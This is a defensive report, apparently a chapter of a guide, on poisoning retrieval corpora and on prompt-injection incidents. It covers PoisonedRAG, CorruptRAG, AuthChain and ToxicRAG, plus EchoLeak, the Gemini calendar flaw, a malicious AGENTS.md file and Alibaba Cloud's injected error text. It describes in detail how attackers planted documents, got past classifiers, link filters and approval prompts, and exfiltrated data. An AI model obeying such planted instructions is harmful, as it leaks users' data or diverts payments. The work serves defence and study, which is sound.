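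The formula makes a strong assumption that attempts are independent, so it can predict too little success or too much. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than predicted, as when the attack success rate against spotlighting rose from 1% to over 95%. But a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again, which makes repeated attempts less effective than predicted. In He and colleagues' experiments, a genetic search had up to 248 attempts at each of 40 hard tasks on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. If every attempt had carried an independent 1% chance of success, the search should have succeeded on about 37 tasks, but it succeeded on only seven. Some of that resistance may be a lack of ability, since this model finishes only 40% of its tasks even without an attack, and it also needs ability to carry out an attacker's instructions. The attacking model was small as well,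 and a stronger one might have found more effective attacks within 248 attempts.

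## How does an attacker get false documents retrieved, and how many are needed?

The supplier's PDF can affect the purchasing assistant only if the search program returns the passage with the hidden line or the false bank account. A corpus may hold millions of passages, but the assistant may read only five per question. *Knowledge poisoning* means adding false or manipulated documents to a corpus so that the search program returns them and the model relies on them. In 2024 the standard method used five planted documents for each question the attacker targeted, while newer methods use one.

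### From the shared folder to the model's context

Retrieval starts when the company collects documents. Employees upload files, software copies in emails and wiki pages, and a crawler may download web pages. Anyone who can write to one of these sources, as the suppliers can through the shared folder, has some influence over what the system retrieves.

A program then extracts the text of each file and splits it into passages of perhaps a hundred words. The company chooses the program and the passage length, but the writer of a document can still influence what the passages contain. A short statement that makes sense on its own will survive the splitting, and an extraction program can pick up text that a human reader never sees. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions PhantomText, a published toolkit that hides text at this stage.

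Next, an *embedding model*, also called an encoder, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developer has trained it to give texts about similar things vectors that point in similar directions. Whoever supplies the encoder could train a hidden preference into it, and Xu and colleagues describe several such attacks. The writer of a document influences its vector just by choosing its words.

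The company stores the vectors in an index, which a program can search quickly. An intruder who can write straight to the index can skip the earlier steps. When an employee asks a question Q, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and the search program (the *retriever*) gives every passage T a score:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, often the same one, and Sim is a measure that increases as the directions of two vectors get closer. The employee's wording of the question affects the ranking. Finally, the application copies the k highest-scoring passages into the context. The application's developer sets k and writes the instructions around the passages.

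The score does not measure whether a document is true, and most published attacks exploit this before retrieval begins. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by planting content in the corpus. Only four of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with protecting that stage.

### The two conditions

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer a target question Q with a false answer R. Write D for the clean corpus, P for the planted passage, and E_k for the k passages that the retriever returns. The attacker succeeds if

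LLM(Q, E_k(Q; D ∪ {P})) = R

P enters this expression only through the set of retrieved passages. If P isn't in that set, the model reads exactly what it would have read without the attack. So P must rank in the top k, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the *retrieval condition*. The model must also answer R once it has read P, which is the *generation condition*. The chance of success is therefore a product:

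P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer R, given retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is a copy of it, which contains no answer. A false paragraph that answers the question persuasively may be worded too differently from it to rank well.

PoisonedRAG avoids the conflict by building each text P from two parts, S followed by I (P = S ⊕ I). Part I is a false passage of about 30 words. The attacker has a language model write it, gives it to a model as the only context, and generates new versions until the model answers R, which took about two attempts on average. Part S raises the similarity score. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S, and one with a copy of the retriever can adjust S word by word to raise the score further.

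Testing I by itself is a shortcut, because in real use the model will also read passages that contradict it. Zou and colleagues argue only that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other passages.

Their experiments tested the two parts separately and together. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the retriever nearly always returned planted texts that contained only part S, a copy of the question, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. With part I alone, the retriever returned about half of the planted texts, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With both parts, it succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the attack succeeded every time with part I alone, so a false statement on the right subject sometimes ranks well enough without a copy of the question.

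### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three question sets, planted five texts for each question, and had the retriever return five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, an attacker with no access to the retriever succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, whose corpus held 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The attack succeeded on 99% for HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages, and on 91% for MS-MARCO, with 8,841,823 passages from web pages found through Bing.

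When the team asked 1,000 questions that the attack didn't target, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A company that checks its assistant with a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

With five planted texts and only five passages retrieved, though, the model usually had no genuine passage to compare them with. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about retrieval than about how a model handles conflicting passages. Zou and colleagues also tried retrieving 50 passages, so that only about a tenth of the context was false, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

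### Why a large corpus gives little protection

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant which bank account a chair supplier uses. The corpus holds 2,000 passages, k is 5, and the best matches have these invented scores:

| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Planted notice about the supplier's new account | 0.85 |
| Finance record with the supplier's account number | 0.82 |
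| Signed contract | 0.79 |
| Last year's invoice | 0.74 |
| Company policy on paying suppliers | 0.71 |
| Older quote from the same supplier | 0.66 |

The model reads the top five rows, and the planted notice has pushed out the older quote. If the company then adds two million passages about holiday rules, canteen menus and server maintenance, the top five stay the same, because none of the new passages scores above 0.50 on this question.

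A planted passage reaches the context whenever fewer than k clean passages score higher, so the notice doesn't need to rank first. At 0.70 it would still take fifth place, because only four clean passages score higher, but at 0.65 it would not be retrieved. Enough good passages on the same question can keep it out. If the finance department had filed five more records that all scored above 0.85, the notice would not reach the model.

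Zou and colleagues tested this with a corpus nearly eight times as large: all of English Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 passages. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 95%. It was 100% on HotpotQA and 94% on MS-MARCO.

One false passage in a corpus of 2.7 million leaves more than 99.9999% of the corpus clean, but it makes up one in five of the passages retrieved for the question it targets. The average quality of a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular answer.

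### From five documents to one

Planting five documents takes more work than planting one and leaves more for a defender to find. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. The PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded between 52% and 83% of the time on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. One reason is that few relevant passages compete with the planted text. In a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five returned.

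Their own attack, CorruptRAG, raised the success rate to between 84% and 98%. Its text also starts with the question, but then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as out of date and presents the false answer as the latest finding. This gives the model a reason to reject the correct answer when it appears in other passages. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. A language model asked to look for attacks flagged 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, since they contain no instruction.

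*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack aimed at harder questions, such as those in HotpotQA, which often require a model to join facts from several passages. AuthChain first extracts the people, places and relations in the question. A language model then writes one passage that connects all of them and leads to the false answer, and a second model call checks for missing links. The last step claims authority by adding an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. Against the full corpus, AuthChain's average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. With GPT-4 on HotpotQA, the connected evidence alone succeeded 62% of the time, the claimed authority alone 66%, and the two together 86%.

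### ToxicRAG

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack that uses only one document per question. The document tells a short story in which people used to accept the correct answer, until some discovery or review overturned it, and gives a list of institutions that now accept the false one. The story adds an invented reason to CorruptRAG's bare claim that an answer is outdated. A language model writes the story, and the attacker revises it up to twice if another model call doesn't produce the false answer from it.

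The targets were four small models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most susceptible model tested. The PoisonedRAG row uses five planted texts per question, and the other rows use one.

| Attack | Passages searched | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Full corpora | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
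| CorruptRAG | Full corpora | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| AuthChain | Full corpora | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| ToxicRAG | Small samples | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and test conditions differ. Lu and colleagues therefore reran the older attacks on their own four models with one document each. ToxicRAG matched the best older attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

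That lead of 5 or even 11 points doesn't settle which attack is strongest if repeating the experiment can move the result by 17 points. A separate experiment in the same paper used Llama-3-8B with the same retriever and settings as the main test. ToxicRAG scored 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main test, 70% on HotpotQA, compared with 80%, and 56% on MS-MARCO, compared with 62%. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the paper gives no error ranges.

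The corpora were also tiny. Lu and colleagues kept only the clean passages that the benchmarks link to the 100 chosen questions, which left 115 to 127 for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA. They added 100 false documents to each, which made up nearly half of the first index and a third of the second, a share few real attackers could reach.

The MS-MARCO result is more useful because its sample held 9,139 clean passages, or about 91 per question, so the planted document competed with far more passages on its own subject. The retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, but the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions. The model was very unlikely to give the false answer without reading the planted document, so the attack must have worked more than nine times in ten when the retriever returned one. With the older PoisonedRAG text, the retriever returned a planted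 document for 88% of questions in this test, but the attack succeeded on only 34% to 43%.

Lu and colleagues varied the HotpotQA corpus from 1,000 to 100,000 documents and reported that ToxicRAG's success changed less with corpus size than CorruptRAG's did. They did not test any defences, larger models, keyword search or a commercial system.

### Must the attacker know the question?

All four attacks start from a known question, but its exact wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, even though its planted texts began with the original wording. AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six points on any model and sometimes rose on HotpotQA.

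The attacker needs to know the subject users will ask about, and many business questions are easy to predict. For example, an attacker who wants to divert a supplier's payments can expect someone to ask for the supplier's bank details.

The surrounding conversation has a larger effect. When the AuthChain team added three rounds of related discussion before the target question, the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The team suspects that the earlier discussion supplied evidence for the correct answer. Agents are also harder to attack. PoisonedRAG succeeded between 52% and 72% of the time against an agent that wrote its own search queries, even with five texts per question.

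An attacker who wants to distort a whole topic can't write a document for every possible question, so some attacks target questions that haven't been asked yet. Xu and colleagues describe GASLITE, which shapes a text to rank well for unseen questions about a concept, and MIRAGE, which uses a model to generate different kinds of users and the questions they would ask. They count 31 of the 64 attack papers as describing attacks with broad targets like these, although that number includes attempts to extract private data.

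### Can the attacker write to the corpus?

None of the published success rates includes the chance of getting the document in. Each team adds its documents directly and measures what happens next. To estimate the risk to a real system, a company would have to multiply again:

P(attack works) = P(document enters the index) × P(retrieved) × P(answer R, given retrieved)

An attacker's ability to add or change documents varies greatly between systems. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A private corpus that only three people may edit is much harder to tamper with, though an insider or someone with a stolen account could still do it. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its tests mainly used public sources and that private collections with strict checks need separate study. Controls on what enters the index can make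 tampering harder.

The purchasing assistant falls between these cases. Its corpus is private, but a dishonest supplier can already write to it.

### Do stronger models notice the contradiction?

The AuthChain paper used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. It created false documents by changing the answer in genuine ones, then made a second version with claimed authority added. It mixed these with correct documents and recorded how often each model gave the false answer.

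| Model | Half the documents correct: plain / with authority | Three-quarters correct: plain / with authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% / 71.7% | 7.6% / 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% / 55.4% | 16.8% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% / 55.5% | 2.5% / 46.1% |

GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5 at rejecting a plain falsehood. When half the documents were correct, adding a claim of authority to the falsehood tripled GPT-4o's rate of false answers, though GPT-4o still did better than GPT-3.5. When there were three correct documents for every false one, the two models performed almost equally on falsehoods with a claim of authority, and all three models gave the false answer more than 40% of the time.

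The instructions given to the model may explain some of this. Both Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues told the model to answer from the supplied passages or say it didn't know. Under that instruction, one of the small models in the ToxicRAG tests repeated the claim that a wrist sprain gives a person the ability to fly. Different instructions can help a good deal. AstuteRAG, which makes the model check the passages against its own knowledge before answering, cut AuthChain's success rate with GPT-4o from 81–88% to 23–40%.

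But a model that always relied on its own memory over retrieved documents would reject a genuine policy change along with a forged one. Its general knowledge also doesn't include private facts, such as which bank account a supplier uses. Only the other documents can contradict a forgery about a private fact, which is why some defences compare the retrieved passages or vote among them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, filters out the outliers, assuming that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned.

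The newest large model tested in the four attack papers is a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Current frontier models may be better at spotting invented institutions, especially if they can look them up, but these experiments can't show how much better.

### Would hybrid search or reranking change the odds?

The main experiments all used *dense* retrieval, the vector method described above. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) contrasts it with *sparse* retrieval, which scores a passage by the exact words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search combines the two scores. Many systems also use a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top few dozen passages and reorders them.

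None of the four attack papers measures the effect of hybrid search or reranking. Hybrid search should do little against PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG, because their planted texts begin with the question and so contain nearly all its words. It might do more against ToxicRAG, whose documents read like ordinary prose. A reranker that scores relevance will probably rank a planted passage highly too, since the passage answers the question directly.

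The closest evidence comes from CRAG, a system in which a small model grades the retrieved passages for quality before the main model uses them. With five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 74% to 78% of the time against CRAG, compared with 91% to 99% against the basic system, so checking relevance a second time helps somewhat. A reranker that also considered who wrote a passage would add a check that the attacker couldn't influence by rewording the text.

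Defence researchers sometimes assume that planted documents rank higher than they do in practice. Kim and colleagues make the task harder in their tests by assuming that every planted passage outranks every clean one. In the ToxicRAG experiment on Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for only 47% of questions.

### The open web

Anyone can publish on the open web, so the objection about write access largely doesn't apply there. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker could post fake news or host a website for a retrieval system to collect, and they list Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that retrieve from the web.

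Of the datasets in these experiments, MS-MARCO is the most like such products, because its passages come from real web pages. On the full MS-MARCO corpus, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG got its single text into the top five for 99% of questions, and it succeeded on 86% to 96% of them, depending on the model. But Zhang and colleagues put that text straight into a fixed collection. On the live web, a crawler must first find the attacker's page, and the page must then outrank established sites in a search engine that may also consider links, reputation and signs of spam. Popular questions have many good pages competing for the top places, but a new page could rank well with little effort for an obscure question, such as one about a small supplier, which may have almost none.

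These results don't establish an attacker's odds of success against a live search engine, because Lu and colleagues deliberately submitted nothing to a public one and the other three teams also worked with fixed collections.

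## What has happened when deployed systems read untrusted content?

Deployed products have failed in much the same ways as the systems in the experiments, though few public reports describe attacks on real victims. Most describe demonstrations, such as EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw, in which researchers break a live product, tell its maker and publish after the fix. In the third case below, a security firm found a hostile file on a customer's computer. In the fourth, a cloud provider sent instructions to an agent that one of its customers was running.

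### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions using text it retrieves from their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could email an employee and later receive confidential data from that employee's Copilot. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, and didn't have to click on anything. Itay Ravia (2025) describes his team's attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

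The inbox was Copilot's weakest input because anyone can send an email. Much of the rest of the system was well controlled. Only employees could query Copilot, and it could read only what the employee asking could read. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, and a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The page that displayed the answers also had a *content security policy*, which lists the sites a browser may load images from.

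Ravia's team got past these controls one at a time. They worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through. The instructions had Copilot find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of the attacker's web address. Copilot's filter removed links in the usual format but missed a second format that puts the address on a separate line.

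The employee would still have had to click the link, so the team changed it to an image, which a browser fetches automatically. The request for the image would carry the data. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed those from Microsoft's own sites. The team first found a SharePoint address that would forward the request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any page without an invitation. When the browser requested the image through Teams, Teams sent the data to the attacker's server.

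Like any planted document, the email also had to meet the retrieval condition. Ravia's team wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. If Copilot split the email into passages, each would match different questions. The team had considered changing random characters instead. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, this reduced a text's similarity to its original to as little as 0.7, lower than the model's score for two unrelated phrases. They dropped the idea because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

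The email was dangerous because Copilot was allowed to read the employee's data. Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was a confused deputy. Under the low-water-mark rule, an answer based partly on an outsider's email would have had the same integrity level as the email, which would have been too low to trigger a request to an outside server.

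The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and retrieved files. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). But nobody has reported a loss. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral's academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), reports no evidence that anyone used the attack. Neither explains how Microsoft checked, but it could have searched its own records because Copilot and the Teams address both run on its servers.

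Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of Microsoft's entry for the flaw, marks Copilot as a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Public accounts give less detail about what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, it now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The first change blocks a known route for leaking data. The second removes the least trustworthy input, but Copilot may then miss a relevant email from a customer.

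Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should have stopped which step, but they worked only from public information and ran no experiments. The list is not entirely consistent with the rest of their paper. In the list, the automatic leak gets past a rule limiting Copilot to internal sources by default, but in the text they argue that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used outside emails to answer questions about internal projects.

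Microsoft has since disclosed similar-sounding flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one in Copilot, also rated 9.3 and marked as not exploited. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another, which the company says it has fully fixed. Both entries mention command injection that could disclose information, but neither gives enough detail to show whether the attack resembled EchoLeak.

Microsoft's entry confirms the flaw, but two of Ravia's larger claims rest on the word of his company, Aim, which sold protection against such attacks. He describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product and says that no administrator setting could have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral repeat the first claim but rely on Aim's account. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog note named after Ravia's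 article, treats the attack as part of a longer series, having already seen a dozen products leak data through links. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

### A calendar invitation to Gemini

In an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, the stolen data stayed inside Google Calendar, so stricter rules about links and images would not have stopped the attack. The Hacker News reported the flaw in January 2026, based on work by Miggo Security.

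The attacker sends the user an ordinary calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they have meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the day's events, including the attacker's, and follows the planted instructions. It summarises the user's private meetings, creates a new event with the summary in its description, and gives the user a harmless answer. Miggo found that in many company calendars the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

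Google Calendar's privacy controls would have stopped an outsider from opening the user's private meetings directly. The weakest input was the invitation's description, which an outsider could write. Gemini could act on instructions in it with the user's permission to read the whole calendar and create events. The attack could therefore expose private meetings and add deceptive events, compromising both confidentiality and integrity.

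The attack was a demonstration, and The Hacker News reports no victims. Miggo is the only source for the description of the attack. The Hacker News says the flaw has been addressed but doesn't explain how, so it is unclear whether Google restricted what Gemini reads, restricted what it may write, or only trained it to ignore such instructions.

The difference matters because an application can leak data without contacting an outside website. The same article quotes the security company Praetorian, which warns that any field, log or file a model can write to could carry data out. If the purchasing assistant could write only to a shared order log, a supplier who could read that log could still use it to collect other suppliers' quotes. Adam Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't solve this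 problem once and move on.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents often look in their working folder for a file called AGENTS.md, which programmers use for standing instructions, such as how to test a project. An agent therefore gives the file much the same authority as the operator's instructions in the purchasing example, but it recognises the file by its name and location, which don't show who wrote it.

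In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions for an agent to install malware and send out session tokens. A session token keeps someone logged in to a service, so a thief who has one can get into the account without the password. Someone had built the malware package two years earlier for a separate campaign, and it had gone unnoticed since.

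A coding agent can have several protections, including a carefully trained model, a *sandbox* that restricts what its commands can reach, and prompts that ask the user to approve risky steps. The article doesn't specify which of these the customer had switched on. The weakest input was the Downloads folder, because a website can save some types of file there without asking. Once an agent started in that folder, the file could use the agent's permissions to run commands and read the user's data.

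Of the four cases, this one comes closest to an attack on a real victim, but Forever Security is the only source for it. The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It doesn't know how the file reached the customer and assumes that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website. Its researchers made the same attack work on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which shows that both agents could follow instructions in such a file. Those tests don't show how far the customer's agent got in following the file's instructions.

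No fix followed, because Forever Security considers the agents to be working as designed and sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch. It advises users never to start an agent in Downloads, to read any instruction file they did not write, and to leave approval prompts and sandboxes on. Users who find such a file should assume their tokens have leaked and replace them. They should also check the agent's settings for a network address they didn't choose, since a changed address could send the agent's traffic through someone else's server.

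This advice leaves the user to manage a weakness in the agent's design. A developer could have the agent ask the user before it obeys an unfamiliar instruction file, so that it wouldn't follow a stranger's text just because the filename matched. Users might then approve files without reading them, but the attacker would have to get past one more check.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud through an AI agent found that the provider's responses contained instructions for the agent, even though a paying customer might reasonably trust a cloud provider's official tool. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after about an hour of normal use, queries to several services started returning errors, and some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text.

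The text was a request, presented as a security check, for the agent to send back information about the user and itself. The request covered the computer's login name, the email address attached to the user's code, the public network address and the location of the project's code. It also covered the agent's model, task, operating instructions, limits and permitted tools. The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this, and he sent nothing.

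He then checked whether someone had tampered with his connection. A separate program confirmed that the server had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his computer had no extra certificate that would have let an intruder rewrite the traffic. The text also appeared when he used another program, but only if the request included the exact string that identifies Alibaba's tool. These checks suggested that the text came from the provider, but he ran them all on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

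Alibaba Cloud then confirmed this in a public statement. The company said that frequent requests from a user's AI agent had triggered a measure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would use such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer return them as prompts. This does not fully explain what the developer saw, since a single request with the tool's identifier was enough to produce the text. His earlier hour of heavy use might have caused his account to be flagged, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

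The certificate and encrypted connection worked correctly and proved where the message came from, but the user had asked that source only for the results of cloud queries. The weakest input was the text of the error response, which reached the agent through the same channel as a genuine result. An agent acting on that text could have used its access to local files, settings and its own instructions. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and the company has not said whether it received any.

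In the purchasing example, a company that gave each source a single trust level would probably rate its cloud provider 2 or 3. The low-water-mark rule would then have allowed the agent to act on this message. But the customer had authorised the provider only to answer queries, not to collect details about the customer's computer. A label therefore has to record what a source is trusted for as well as how much it is trusted.

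### What Google and Forcepoint found on the open web

In the same week of April 2026, two companies published the results of searching public websites for planted instructions, known as prompt injections. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. It first searched for well-known injection phrases, then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and finally had people review the results. The phrase search produced many false alarms because researchers and teachers who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

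Most of the planted text fell into six categories.

| Kind | What it asked an AI reader to do |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Change its tone |
| Helpful guidance | Add context to a summary of the page |
| Search promotion | Recommend one business over others |
| Deterrence | Stay away, or open a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Send private information to someone else |
| Destruction | Delete the user's files |

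Google's researchers found only a few attempts at theft, and the example they showed was a site owner's experiment. They also showed a deletion attempt, which they thought was unlikely to work. In repeated scans, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

The other company, Forcepoint, sells security products. Mayur Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites that its researchers found by searching for similar phrases. One contained instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, with a payment link and the steps to complete the transfer. Others contained instructions to disclose an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), make a donation, visit an administrator's page or delete a directory.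 Most of these instructions were hidden from human visitors, for example in one-pixel type, comments in the page's code or metadata.

Several of the ten payloads look more like jokes or self-promotion than attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes some as fairly innocuous, including a request for an AI reader to credit the site's author and recommend his consulting services, and another for a poem about corn. Even the text requesting an API key includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. It may therefore be part of a puzzle, though Sewani treats it as an attempted theft.

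Sewani argues that similar text on several sites suggests organised tools, but the ten examples support this only weakly, since people also copy text from one another. He also describes this kind of injection as actively weaponised, but names no agent that obeyed and no victim who lost money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

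Both searches were better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. The EchoLeak email contained no familiar injection phrase and never mentioned AI, so a search for such phrases would probably have missed it even on a public page. Google also says its search did not cover most social media, and neither search could reach private inboxes, calendars or shared folders. The results show that people are experimenting with planted instructions on public pages, but skilled attackers could still be active elsewhere.

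*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), an academic paper published the same month, also reports such text on the web and describes a growing conflict between automated readers and the sites they use. Some of Google's examples fit that description, as does the Alibaba Cloud case. The people who plant instructions include thieves, but also site owners and service providers who want to control or deter automated visitors.

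### Which protections failed in eleven attacks?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products and records which of five established security principles each violated. The counts below come from the paper's summary table.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows | 11 |
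| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request, with no way around the check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot change the parts that enforce security | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misjudge prompts and settings | 2 |

The attack on Claude Code violated the first two. A hidden instruction in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many network commands, but it ran `ping` without asking. The instruction had the agent put the keys in the name of the computer to contact. `ping` looks up a computer's name before contacting it, and the attacker could read the keys from that lookup.

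Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file. Planted text contained instructions to add commands to the list that Amp could run without approval. The approval system may have worked properly, but Amp could change which commands needed approval. In an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, text on a public code page led Operator to a site where the user was already logged in. Operator copied personal details from that site's settings page and typed them into a text box on the attacker's site.

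The Microsoft 365 Copilot attack in the table predates EchoLeak. It required the user to ask Copilot about a malicious message and then click a link in the answer. The system that EchoLeak exploited would probably fail several of the same tests. For instance, its content security policy checked the browser's request to Teams but not the request that Teams then made to the attacker, which is a failure of complete mediation.

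These counts depend partly on how the paper classified each attack. Its case notes also list a violation of least privilege in the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance in an attack on the code editor Cursor. Counting these would raise least privilege to seven, complete mediation to four and tamper resistance to three, but would not change the order of the first three rows.

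The choice of attacks matters more, because ten of the eleven come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, which is also among the paper's listed affiliations. Many of his demonstrations send private data to an attacker, so it is unsurprising that secure information flow fails every time. An equally careful set of attacks that corrupted answers or diverted payments might give different totals. The table shows how these particular systems broke, but it can't be used to estimate how often each protection fails across all deployed products.

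The paper calls these real-world attacks because the products were real, but Rehberger's write-ups are researchers' demonstrations meant to show that an attack can work. Such reports appear often. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four from separate teams in about ten days of July 2026. In one, researchers found that any browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email. These reports are good evidence that the products are vulnerable, but they reveal little about how often criminals use such attacks.

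### Failures that nobody sees

The people affected may have no reason to report anything. Ravia's email told the recipient never to mention the email, so that Copilot would leave it out of its answer. An employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The Gemini user received an ordinary answer about Tuesday's meetings. The developer in the Alibaba Cloud case investigated because his queries stopped working. He might never have looked if the normal results had arrived along with the planted instructions.

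False documents are even harder to notice. An assistant that repeats a wrong delivery time from a poisoned document has made no suspicious request and sent no data to an attacker. The user may think the model made an ordinary mistake. The company could find the real cause only if it had recorded which passages the model read and someone checked them.

Public databases also record flaws in products rather than how often attackers exploit those flaws. EchoLeak has an entry because Microsoft had a flaw to fix. If OpenAI and Anthropic accept that the AGENTS.md attack involves no bug, neither company has a flaw to list, even though a hostile file reached a real computer.

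Commercial interests can lead the people reporting an incident to overstate or understate the threat. Security companies gain customers when a threat looks serious, while product makers have reason to emphasise that nobody was harmed. These motives don't make a report false, but they do make an independent check, such as the developer's certificate test, stronger evidence than another news article based on the same company's announcement.

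Estimating the number of successful attacks requires knowing how many agents read planted text, how many follow it, and how many have enough authority to cause harm. Google's scan counts some of the planted text, and laboratory tests measure how often agents follow it under particular conditions. None of these sources measures how many agents with access to private data or payments visit the pages that Google and Forcepoint found.

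## What happens when untrusted content is stored or passed to another component?

The low-water-mark rule works along a chain only if every step passes the label on. Many AI applications attach no label. Others label a message within a single conversation but lose the label when a model turns the message into a summary, a saved memory or a request to another agent. The next model then receives unlabeled text from a store or agent that the company controls.

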